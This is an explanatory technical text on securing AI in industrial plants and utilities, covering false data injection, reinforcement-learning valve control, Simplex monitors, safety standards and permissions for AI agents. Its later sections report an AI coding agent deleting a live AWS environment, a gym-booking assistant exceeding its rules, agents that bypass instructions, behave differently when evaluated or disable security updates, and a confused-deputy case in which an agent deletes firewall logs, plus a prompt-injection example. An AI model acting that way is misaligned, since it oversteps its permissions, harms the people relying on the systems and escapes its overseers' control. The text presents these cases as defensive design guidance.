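The attack on all three meters looks exactly like normal operation. On a real grid, the attacker has to change many measurements consistently and know enough about the network to work out *H*. Stolen network diagrams would help, which is another reason to protect engineering data.

Secrecy alone is a weak defence, though. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, used the more realistic nonlinear equations for alternating-current grids and found that error checks can still fail when false measurements fit the physics of the grid, even if the attacker lacks detailed knowledge of the system. They conclude that grids need other defences as well. The same reasoning applies to a twin that accepts data because they fit its model, since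 false data can fit the model too.

### Sensors the attacker cannot change

The last row of the table suggests the best remedy, which is to protect some of the meters. If the attacker cannot alter the third meter, changing the other two produces a large error. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that, in the simplified grid model, protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Together, these measurements are just enough to calculate the whole state. The attacker cannot change these readings, so *Hc* must be zero for each of them. Because they determine the state completely, this is only possible if *c* = 0, which means the attacker cannot shift the state estimate undetected.

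Full protection can be expensive. A simplified model of a grid with 118 nodes has 117 unknown values, so it needs at least 117 protected measurements. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) therefore looks for the cheapest set of meters that protects only the most important parts of the state. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers a fast method for choosing which measurements to protect, and another for placing secure phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current with precise timing.

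*Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (Deng, Xiao and Lu, 2015) criticises most earlier research for assuming that a company could protect some meters absolutely. It assumes instead that the chance of a break-in depends on how much the company spends on each meter, and looks for the cheapest adequate defence. This assumption is more realistic, especially for old control networks without authentication. A second sensor of the same model on the same network would add little protection, because one intruder could alter both.

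The water company's problem is smaller than a national grid's because its twin may change only one setpoint. The company could connect a second pressure gauge to the checking server by its own cable and refuse every request while the two gauges differ by more than, say, 0.2 bar. With the sensor reading 0.6 bar too low, this rule would have stopped the request for 5.4 bar. It would not bring the real pressure back down from 5.9 bar, because the ordinary controller would still be following the false reading. To deal with that, staff need an alarm when the gauges disagree, and the main needs a mechanical relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure without using network data.

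## Reinforcement learning in direct control of two plants

A plant can refuse changes that a digital twin requests, but an AI in closed-loop control operates the equipment itself, and staff see each change only as it happens. The nine security agencies advise companies to limit such control, yet a Japanese rubber manufacturer has used it on a distillation column since 2022, and a Saudi gas plant has used it since 2025. Both use an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), developed by the control-system maker Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Although synthetic rubber is not an essential service, power stations and waterworks use controllers, valves and safety systems similar to those in the rubber plant.

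### How FKDPP learns

Most industrial loops use PID control, which adjusts a valve according to how far a measurement is from its setpoint, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control adds a predictive model that sends setpoints to the PID loops. FKDPP can replace both, because it chooses the valve opening itself. Hiroaki Kanokogi, a Yokogawa manager and co-inventor of FKDPP, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that the company's own survey had found no other AI that did this in a chemical plant.

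FKDPP is a form of reinforcement learning, so each action it tries earns a score. The rule that links each plant state to an action is called a policy. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total score:

total score = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the scores at successive steps, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later scores less weight. Later scores still count, so a policy that opens a valve to save steam now but lets the liquid level drift for the next hour can score badly.

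The parts of the algorithm's name refer to the methods that make this search manageable. Dynamic policy programming subtracts a penalty from the score when a new policy departs too far from the previous one, so a few unusual trials can't overturn what the program has learned. The kernel method estimates the value of an unfamiliar state from similar states the program has already visited. "Factorial" means splitting a combined action into one part per valve. Four valves with ten positions each have 10,000 combinations, but after the split the program has only 40 separate positions to evaluate.

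*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) presents the control of a simulated chemical plant as a first step towards controlling real ones. In an article for the International Society of Automation, Kanokogi describes an earlier test on a simulated plant of this kind, with four valves and nine sensors. FKDPP learned to run it in about 30 trials, whereas reinforcement learning can need millions. He told Hydrocarbon Processing that Yokogawa achieved this by building its knowledge of plant control into the algorithm.

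Engineers still have to design the score, and a score is a poor way to express an absolute limit. Suppose the program loses 100 points for crossing a high-level limit, and a certain valve movement earns 2 points by saving steam but has a 1% chance of crossing the limit. The expected penalty is 1 point, so the program gains on average by making the movement. A penalty of 1,000 points would prevent this, but the program would still make a movement with a 0.1% chance of crossing for the same saving. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints a major remaining challenge in process control, and *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025) also stresses the need to build in safety constraints. Until researchers solve this, something outside the learned policy has to enforce the limits.

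### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The first plant, at Yokkaichi in Japan, belonged to the chemical company JSR and has been part of ENEOS Materials since April 2022. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Staff have to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level and use as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow can cool the equipment suddenly and upset the balance.

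Two valves were the main difficulty. The plant's engineers had tried to automate them with the distributed control system and with advanced process control, but neither worked well enough, so staff adjusted the valves by hand. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer case study, describes how the two companies moved control of the valves to FKDPP in stages.

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column from its design information, and FKDPP learned on it by trial and error.
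2. They checked the resulting model against past records, including its response to earlier problems, and then against live data. Experienced staff judged whether its instructions made sense and entered its valve settings by hand.
3. They connected the model to the control system and let it move the valves.

In the second stage, the model chose the settings it would later apply itself, but only as advice to staff, who entered them and could reject a bad setting before it reached the column. This stage could not fully test the model's behaviour at its own speed, because a person takes longer than a program to enter two settings.

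The model controlled the valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that all the product met the required standard and that staff had to do little more than monitor the process. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met, and its emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Much of the safety at Yokkaichi came from equipment that was there before the AI, although Yokogawa advertises "same safety as conventional systems" as a feature of FKDPP.

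Staff were less relaxed than the press release suggests. In the case study, a member of the production team recalls several phone calls during the trial from colleagues asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Before a trial begins, a plant should establish that anyone on shift can stop the AI without permission, since an unfamiliar movement might be a clever saving or the first sign of a fault.

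In a malfunction, the plant would "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS [distributed control system] operation". In normal operation, staff adjusted these two valves by hand, a skill they now use much less often.

ENEOS Materials adopted the system for routine use in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable control through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and a 40% cut in steam compared with manual control. This cut applies to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to all the plant's steam. In the case study, staff say that the AI keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like to reach 2%.

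### Several agents at a gas plant

FKDPP has a larger task at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide. An acid gas removal unit passes the gas through a liquid containing amines, which absorb both substances. Steam then heats the liquid to drive them off so that the plant can reuse it. Circulating more amine removes more acid gas but requires more power for pumping and more steam for heating.

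In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling the unit directly. The company trained and evaluated them on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process. The agents work through the plant's Yokogawa control system so that its existing safety functions still apply. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the simulator tests covered the agents' behaviour near operating limits, but gives no results. Neither account identifies the valves the agents move or explains how the agents divide the work.

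The first results were a 10–15% cut in amine and steam use, about 5% less power use and far fewer manual interventions. The announcement does not give the amount of hydrogen sulphide left in the treated gas, which is the most important measurement for safety. A controller could save amine by letting that amount rise closer to the permitted limit. This may be acceptable, but it leaves less room for a sudden change in the incoming gas.

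### How far the evidence goes

All these results come from the companies that sell or use the system. Aramco's plant was still under detailed evaluation when the announcement was made, and no later evaluation appears to be public. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, from a 2026 Yokogawa conference, is a newer account of Yokkaichi, but Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. FKDPP also won an award from a panel of engineers, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*, but the panel was judging an innovation, not measuring a plant's performance.

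The steam saving at Yokkaichi is large enough that the AI probably helped. The size of its effect is harder to judge because the comparison is with manual control in an earlier period, and the companies did not explain in their announcement whether they adjusted for weather or production. A fairer test would alternate between the AI and manual control under similar conditions. Yokkaichi was also a favourable place to start because conventional automation had already failed there, whereas a waterworks with well-tuned pumps has less to gain.

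The accounts also differ on what happened after the plant's maintenance shutdown in early 2022. The 2023 announcement says the same model could still be used after engineers had modified the plant, and cites this as evidence of robustness. The case study describes a new, more stable version that went into service in April 2022. Both could be true if the old model still worked but the companies chose to improve it. A buyer should still ask which version produced the year of results.

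It also matters whether the model continues to learn while it runs. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) compares FKDPP to an engineer who is "constantly learning", but the Yokkaichi accounts describe separate versions that staff evaluate and replace. Kanokogi reports that FKDPP learned to control an air-conditioning system at one of Yokogawa's own factories in about 20 trials on the real equipment during a production stoppage, then refined its model over the following months. It cut gas use by 3.6%. Learning on live equipment was reasonable there because the main risk was to production. At a gas plant, a model that changes itself after approval would make the earlier tests less useful, so the company should freeze each version and test the next one separately.

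### From a separate computer into the controller

In the design that Donepudi and colleagues describe, FKDPP runs on its own computer between Levels 2 and 3 of the plant. It exchanges data with the control system through OPC, a common standard for connecting industrial software. An intruder who took over that computer could send valve settings, so the control system should check them as strictly as requests from a digital twin.

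Yokogawa (2026) announced in a Japanese-language press release that AI functions would become a standard part of its CENTUM control system from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the AI control function runs inside the field controller, alongside the ordinary loops. AI writes the site's articles, which are published without human review, so a buyer should confirm the claim with Yokogawa. If the claim is correct, the plant no longer needs a network connection between the AI and the controller. But the AI would share hardware with the ordinary control functions, and a company could no longer isolate it by unplugging one computer. The company would need proof that a fault in the AI block cannot delay or stop the other loops.

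### A simple controller that takes over

Stopping the AI by hand works only if someone notices the problem in time. The Simplex architecture stops the AI automatically. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could test new control software on a running system without endangering that system.

A Simplex system has two controllers. The first is complex and efficient, and engineers do not have to prove that it is safe. The second is simple enough for them to verify thoroughly, though it may waste energy or reduce output. A monitor watches the process and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the process within its limits. In a plant with FKDPP, the learned policy would be the complex controller, and the simple one might just close a valve.

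The hard part is choosing when to switch from the learned controller to the simple one. A monitor that switches only when the process reaches its limit is too late, because valves take time to move. Engineers therefore calculate the recoverable region, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still prevent a violation. The monitor must switch before the learned controller could take the process out of that region.

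Consider a tank with a floor area of 10 m² and no outflow. Water enters at 0.5 m³ per second, so the level rises by 0.05 m per second. The safety system trips at 4.0 m, and the inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close. If water keeps entering at the full rate until the valve has closed, the level rises by another:

0.05 × 20 = 1.0 m

The simple controller must therefore take over by 3.0 m. If the monitor checks the level only every 10 seconds, the water could pass the takeover level just after a check and rise by 0.5 m before the next one. Takeover must then come by 2.5 m. In general, if *L* is the trip level, *Q* the inflow, *A* the floor area, *c* the closing time and *m* the time between checks:

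highest safe takeover level = *L* − (*Q*/*A*)(*c* + *m*)

| Conditions | Rise before the inflow stops | Takeover must come by |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 1.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Check every 10 seconds | 1.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Check every second | 1.05 m | 2.95 m |
| Check every 10 seconds, and a worn valve takes 30 seconds to close | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Check every 10 seconds, and the sensor may read 0.2 m too low | 1.5 m | 2.3 m |

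The calculation is conservative, because the flow through a closing valve falls before it stops. If the flow fell steadily to zero over the 20 seconds, the level would rise by only 0.5 m. However, with these takeover levels the water would just reach the trip level in the worst case, so a real design needs extra margin.

With checks every 10 seconds, the learned controller can use only the lower 2.5 m of the tank, which may remove much of the benefit of installing it. Checking every second lets it use another 0.45 m and is probably much cheaper than a faster valve.

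The trip at 4.0 m is a separate safeguard and needs its own calculation. If the safety system closes the same slow valve, the water could rise to 5.0 m. The tank must be tall enough for that level, or the safety system needs a faster valve of its own. A separate valve is better, because if the simple controller and the trip shared one and it stuck, both would fail.

The engineers also have to decide when to return control to the AI. If the monitor did so as soon as the level fell below 2.5 m, a faulty policy could repeatedly fill the tank until the simple controller stopped it. It would be safer to wait until the level is well below the takeover point and a member of staff has found out why the switch happened.

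The published accounts of Yokkaichi and Fadhili do not describe a Simplex monitor. Both plants have safety functions that intervene at fixed limits, and Yokkaichi's staff can stop the AI, but neither is an automatic handover that allows for the valve's closing time. Such a handover could help at Yokkaichi. The simple controller would only have to move the two valves to positions that engineers know to be safe and hold them there until staff took over. It would not have to produce good butadiene, which conventional control could not do well enough there.

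### Where a verified takeover can still fail

The proof that a simple controller is safe depends on assumptions about the plant. Suppose engineers connect a second supply pipe to the tank, raising the inflow to 0.7 m³ per second, and forget to update the monitor. The water now rises by 1.4 m while the valve closes, so it reaches 4.4 m even if the level is monitored continuously and the simple controller takes over at 3.0 m. The controller works as designed, but its design assumes the old inflow. Engineers should therefore redo the calculation and check the AI again whenever the equipment changes.

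An error in the simulator can affect both controllers. If the simulated valve closes in 10 seconds but the real one takes 20, the AI learns to run the tank too full, and the engineers may set the takeover level too high, at 3.5 m. More simulated tests would repeat the error, so the company should time the real valve and repeat that measurement as the valve ages.

This problem may be greater with the newer method that Donepudi and colleagues describe. Engineers built the Yokkaichi simulator from design information, whereas in the newer method software learns a simulator from two years of a plant's records. This is quicker for plants with poor drawings, but the records mostly cover periods when people ran the plant and avoided danger. The Yokkaichi staff say FKDPP sometimes moves the valves in ways no person would think of, and they could not adjust both valves at once. A simulator trained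 on records of their work would have little data on those movements. Engineers could compare its predictions with design calculations before trusting a policy that depends on them.

Wrong sensor readings are more dangerous because they can prevent the takeover. If the level sensor sticks at 2.0 m, the AI keeps filling the tank and the monitor does not switch because the reading looks normal. An intruder who controls the reading can produce the same result. Like the checking server in the digital-twin example, the monitor needs a second, independent sensor, and it should switch when the two sensors disagree.

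The tank also has a clear safe action, closing the inlet. An electricity grid has no such simple option, because supply must match demand at every moment. Suppose 200 battery sites each supply 20 MW under AI control, and each has a simple controller that disconnects the battery when the grid's frequency falls below the same threshold. This protects each battery, but if the frequency falls below the threshold everywhere, the grid loses 4,000 MW when it is already short of power, and the frequency falls further. Engineers could verify every site separately and still miss this problem. The sites need different thresholds or a fallback that keeps supplying power, and the grid company has to test how they behave together.

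A similar question arises at Fadhili on a smaller scale. Changing the flow of amine affects how much steam the unit needs to regenerate it, so one agent's safe action can require another to adjust. Yokogawa describes the agents as coordinated, but testing each agent alone would not show that they are safe together, particularly if one stops while the others continue.

### What the safety standards allow

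Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a level switch closing a valve. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the electronic systems that provide it, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both use safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only occasionally, SIL 1 permits between one failure per 10 demands and one per 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

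Under IEC 61508, developers are expected to specify what the software must do, trace each requirement through the design and test the result. This suits the rule "close the valve at 4.0 m". A learned policy consists of numbers from training, and an engineer usually cannot point to the part that implements a given requirement. The tables of software techniques in the standard's 2010 edition mark AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. That entry covers only fault correction, not all machine learning, but the standard has no established way to show that a learned component meets a SIL. The second edition of IEC 61511, from 2016, has no specific rules for machine learning either.

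At both plants, FKDPP is part of the ordinary control system, and the safety functions are separate. IEC 61511 allows this but limits how reliable a company may assume the ordinary control system to be. Unless the company builds that system to the safety standard, it may not assume fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

An AI that fails more often than the controller it replaces needs a more reliable safety system. Suppose a company will accept one overflow in 5,000 years. If the ordinary controller lets the level reach the trip point once in 10 years, the trip can fail in at most 1 of 500 demands, which is within SIL 2. If the AI lets the level reach the trip point once a year, the trip can fail in at most 1 of 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. The company could therefore need a more expensive safety system even though the AI is not part of it.

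The available operating record is too short to rule this out. After *T* hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. For the 840-hour trial, that limit is one failure in 280 hours. A full year without one lowers it to one in about 2,900 hours. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without one, or 34 years on a single column. Several plants could pool their records, but only if their processes and versions of the model were similar enough. The companies reported no problems in the year-long test, which is good news but on its own supports only a modest claim about safety.

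ISO and IEC addressed the gap more directly in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can fully cover Class I. Class II needs additional methods to reduce the risk sufficiently, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. The report also groups uses of AI by how they relate to a safety function. AI may carry out the function, help engineers develop it, affect it indirectly, or have no effect on it because the two are sufficiently separated. FKDPP at Yokkaichi seems to fit the indirect category, since its mistakes could make the safety system act more often.

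The technical report also discusses supervision functions that keep an AI system within safe limits, which is the principle behind Simplex. For a company to count a Simplex monitor towards its required risk reduction, the monitor, the simple controller, their sensor and valve must all meet the relevant SIL and be independent of the AI. A monitor that runs as another program on the AI's computer would be hard to justify.

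ISO/IEC TR 5469 is informative, so a company cannot certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification with requirements, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, and IEC has been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508. Both were still in draft in 2025. A company that signs a contract before the final texts are published should ask the vendor which edition or draft it followed, and should keep the learned controller outside every function that needs a SIL.

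## Permissions for AI agents: the Amazon Web Services outage of December 2025

The AI controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili can move certain valves. An AI agent with administrator permissions can change the computers themselves, for example by deleting a server that staff and other software depend on. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let a coding agent called Kiro change a live system. A service for customers then went down for a reported 13 hours.

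Kiro had no connection to an industrial control system, and the outage put nobody in danger. But a utility faces the same decision about permissions if it lets an agent maintain its servers or plan its repairs.

### What happened to Cost Explorer

Amazon launched Kiro, a coding tool, in July 2025. It turns a request into a detailed specification and then into code, documents and tests, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Kiro can also make changes itself.

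AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud computing, failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. AWS has 39 regions worldwide. Amazon says that computing, storage and databases kept running and that no customer contacted the company about the interruption.

The account of Kiro's part comes from the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", presumably the servers and settings on which the service ran. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

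Amazon confirmed the outage to Reuters on 20 February 2026 but attributed it to user error, as Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported. The two accounts compare as follows.

| Point | Amazon employees, through the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The agent deleted a live environment | An engineer used a role with "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | No second person had to approve the change | By default, Kiro asks its user before it acts |
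| Part played by AI | Engineers let the agent work without intervention, so the outage was "entirely foreseeable" | A coincidence; any tool or manual action could have caused it |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Other outages | A second one, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer | None in AWS |

On the last point, an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

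Amazon's and its employees' accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. The role gave the agent permission to delete the environment, and the agent chose to do so. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand. But an experienced engineer would probably hesitate before deleting a live service to fix it, and employees complained that nobody had a chance to hesitate. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but published no error rates to support this.

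Amazon has not said whether Kiro's confirmation step was missing because the engineer had switched it off, or failed because the engineer had approved the deletion. The explanation may be in Amazon's internal review, but the company publishes only about one full review of an outage a year, according to The Stack.

Public records of the case also need careful reading. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although even the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed the agent to make changes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* gives both versions and notes that Amazon disputes the first.

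### What Amazon changed afterwards

AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production (its live systems). The Stack points out that the company did not define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers access by agents. If a colleague only approves access at the start of a session, the agent can still delete the environment an hour later. A colleague who had to approve the deletion itself would have had a chance to stop it.

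In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Amazon removed the reference before the meeting it had prepared the document for. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

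PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a rule but admits that its systems let an engineer's error have a "broader impact than it should have". In that incident the AI only gave advice and a person made the change, so restricting the agent's permissions would not have helped. The engineer's own permissions were too broad to limit the damage from such a mistake.

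### Why cloud services matter to a utility

A utility may use a cloud service to forecast demand, monitor machines or schedule crews. If the service fails, the pumps normally keep running, but staff lose information and have to do some of the work by hand. An AWS outage in October 2025, much larger than the one in December, disrupted Reddit, Fortnite and many other services at once, which shows how many companies can depend on one provider. The cause was an error in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into network addresses, not an AI coding tool.

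A utility that used Cost Explorer in the affected region would have been unable to check its cloud costs there for a few hours. The harm would be far greater if an agent with similar permissions deleted the server that runs a supervisory system. The PLCs would continue with their last setpoints, but control-room staff could no longer see the plant on their screens or change a setpoint from there.

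### Seven limits on an agent's access

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the NSA and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released guidance on AI agents. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, covers agents built on language models, and much of it concerns access rights. The example of an agent that plans pump maintenance for a water company illustrates the main limits the guidance recommends.

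Kiro worked with an engineer's permissions. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic key. The water company can then give the agent fewer rights than the planner who uses it. The agencies also recommend keeping a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent that is not on the register.

**Short-lived credentials.** A stolen password that never expires works until somebody notices the theft. If the agent runs once a night and receives a credential valid for 15 minutes, a working credential exists for only about 1% of the day. Short lifetimes do not stop an intruder who can request new credentials from the agent's computer, so the system that issues them should also check the time and purpose of each request.

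**Authorisation for every action.** An agent's permission can go out of date while it is working. For example, at 8:00 the agent may have good reason to schedule repairs on pump 7. At 9:00 its backup, pump 6, breaks down. A system that checked the agent's rights only at the start would still accept its request at 10:00 to take pump 7 out of service. The agencies therefore want a central service to check each request when the agent makes it.

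Reading and acting should be separate roles. The guidance suggests an "Orchestrator" to coordinate the work, a "Reader" to collect information and an "Actuator" to carry out actions. A prompt injection in a contractor's report then reaches only the reader, which cannot submit anything. The separation fails if the reader passes the contractor's wording on to the actuator, so the reader should pass on only fixed fields, such as a pump number and a date.

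The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes, though. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad requests, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they always miss the same requests. A simple program with fixed rules may be a better second checker. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that rates its own actions could rate a deletion as routine.

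**An agent should not control its own permissions.** An agent that can edit its own role has, in effect, every right the role system can grant. The same problem arises when an agent creates helper agents. The agencies call for rights passed on this way to expire and for a record of who granted them.

An agent should not have write access to logs, because it could edit the record of its actions to hide a mistake or an attack. The software that receives the agent's requests should write the log and store it where the agent's account cannot change it. A person should review any request to delete records.

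Two of these limits could have prevented the Kiro outage. If the agent had had its own identity, it could have been denied the right to delete a live environment, and an approval rule for irreversible actions would have required a second person to approve the deletion. Short-lived credentials and protected logs would not have prevented the outage, because Kiro was using valid access for a job its engineers had given it.

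Companies often grant broad rights because an agent with narrow ones stops halfway through a job. A coding agent sometimes needs to delete and rebuild an environment, for example to test an installation. A company can allow this on a test copy and have a separate, more restricted process apply the finished change to the live system. It could also delay deletion, so that a "deleted" server is switched off but remains recoverable for a day.

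### The confused deputy

An agent with more rights than its users can become a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them. The guidance gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the employee has no right to do. The record shows a trusted agent at work, which delays detection.

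The mistake is to check only the agent's rights. If *G* is the set of actions the agent may take and *U* is the set its user may take, the system should allow only actions that are in both:

permitted actions = *G* ∩ *U*

Suppose the maintenance agent can submit orders for spare parts, while a contractor can only report faults. When the contractor asks the agent to order a motor, the purchasing system should reject the order because it is not in *U*. To make this check possible, the agent's software must attach the user's verified identity to each request, since a name that the model writes into the text could be false.

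This rule does not stop every attack. If a supplier hides an instruction to order a motor in a report, and a planner with purchasing rights asks the agent to summarise that report, the rule allows the order because both the planner and the agent have the right to place it. One remedy is to remove the agent's right to submit orders for the rest of any session in which it has read outside text. A planner would then have to start a new session to place an order.

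### Why limits belong outside the model

A company can instruct an agent never to delete a live server, but the agencies warn that agents may bypass such instructions to reach their goals and may behave differently when being evaluated. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent does harm without any attacker being involved. Its goal is to keep a system running, so it disables security updates because they require restarts.

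An agent that breaks a rule in only one of every 1,000 actions still breaks one every five days on average if it takes 200 actions a day. If its account lacks permission to delete servers, any attempt to delete one fails, regardless of why the model made it.

In a case from Australia in August 2026 with much lower stakes, an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026, citing ABC News). The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. The booking system evidently did not enforce its time limit on every request. A check on the gym's server would have stopped any agent or person, while better instructions would have restrained only this assistant.

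External limits on an agent also have to cover the tools it uses. A rule against deleting servers offers little protection if the agent can run arbitrary commands under another account. A short list of specific functions, such as "read vibration history for one pump", is safer than a general command line, but engineers have to build and maintain each function.

### Permissions for a maintenance-planning agent

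The table shows how the water company might set up its agent. The last column matters most, because each limit has to hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

| Access | System or data | What the agent may do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Pump measurements | Query the copy in the buffer zone | A read-only account and a one-way gateway between the plant and the copy |
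| Reads | Manuals and drawings | Open those for the pump in the current job | The document server, which checks the job number |
| Reads | Crew calendar | See availability and qualifications, without personal details | A filtered copy of the calendar |
| Drafts | Work orders and parts lists | Create and edit its own drafts | The work-order system, which ignores drafts until someone submits them |
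| Submits for approval | Finished work orders | Send them to a maintenance supervisor | The supervisor's separate account |
| Submits for approval | Parts orders | Send them to the purchasing department | A spending limit in the purchasing system |
| Submits for approval | Requests to take a pump out of service | Send them to the supervisor and the control room, which must both agree | A check that the backup pump is available, and control-room staff, who stop the pump themselves |
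| Can never reach | PLCs, setpoints and the safety instrumented system | Nothing | No network route |
| Can never reach | Accounts, permissions and firewall rules | Nothing | No account on those systems |
| Can never reach | Logs and backups | Nothing | Separate servers that refuse the agent's identity |

When the maintenance model warns of a worn bearing in pump 7, the agent reads the pump's history and manual, finds a qualified technician and drafts a work order. The supervisor corrects the draft and approves it. The control room then stops the pump at a suitable time. The agent saves the supervisor most of the paperwork and needs no permission to operate the plant.

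Drafting can still cause harm. If the work order names the wrong isolation valve, a technician could open a pipe that is still under pressure. The supervisor may miss the error because of automation bias, so a signature alone is a weak safeguard. The technician should lock the valve shut and check a pressure gauge before starting work, whoever wrote the order.

As with digital twins, the company also has to check combinations of requests. The agent might propose work on pump 7 for Monday and on its backup for Tuesday, and a different supervisor might approve each job. If Monday's job overruns into Tuesday, both pumps will be out of service. The check on the backup pump should run again just before each job begins, using the plant's current state rather than the agent's plan.

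### Zero trust on old control networks

These limits are part of an approach called zero trust, in which each request must pass a check of identity, context and risk, and a system does not trust a user, device or program merely because it is on the right network. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA and four other US government bodies wrote and published in April 2026, discusses how to apply this approach in plants and calls the blanket use of office-style zero trust there "neither reasonable nor feasible."

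Old equipment is again the main obstacle, since giving each agent a separate identity does not help when a PLC cannot check who sent a command. CISA recommends compensating controls, which are safeguards placed around a device that lacks adequate security of its own.

A jump host is a heavily protected computer in the buffer zone that serves as the only entrance for remote access. It can require a password and a second proof of identity before anyone reaches equipment that lacks these checks. A gateway can carry an old protocol inside an encrypted, authenticated tunnel. Where controllers support it, engineers can also set read and write permissions for individual data points, so that a program can read a pump's vibration but not change its speed.

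All of these protect only traffic that passes through them, as Help Net Security notes of gateways. If a technician plugs a laptop running an agent into the network behind the gateway, the PLC will accept the agent's commands. The permission table therefore relies on the absence of a network route, which works whether or not the PLC can recognise the sender.

CISA also tells companies not to connect the identity systems of the office and the plant. Intruders have stolen office credentials to move into control networks that accepted the same accounts. The maintenance agent's identity should therefore not exist in the plant's system. If the company later wants an agent inside the plant, it should create a new one there with its own credentials.

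Checking every action can itself become dangerous, because staff still need to start the pumps if the central authorisation service fails during a flood. CISA therefore insists on emergency access and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the usual checks but have a limited lifespan and are strictly audited. An agent should not have such an account. When the authorisation service is down, the agent should stop and control-room staff should carry on. The plant's authorisation service should also run on site, so that a cloud outage cannot lock anyone out.

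CISA warns that temporary permissions must be granted in time, because staff who wait too long may set up unofficial access of their own.

The guide recommends a formal review of changes to the plant, covering engineering, safety, operations and maintenance, with a full backup immediately before and after each change. This is much stricter and slower than review by one colleague. It suits an agent that proposes a few changes a month, but would cancel out the advantage of one that reconfigures equipment every hour. A recent backup might have shortened the Kiro outage, although Amazon has not explained why recovery took so long.

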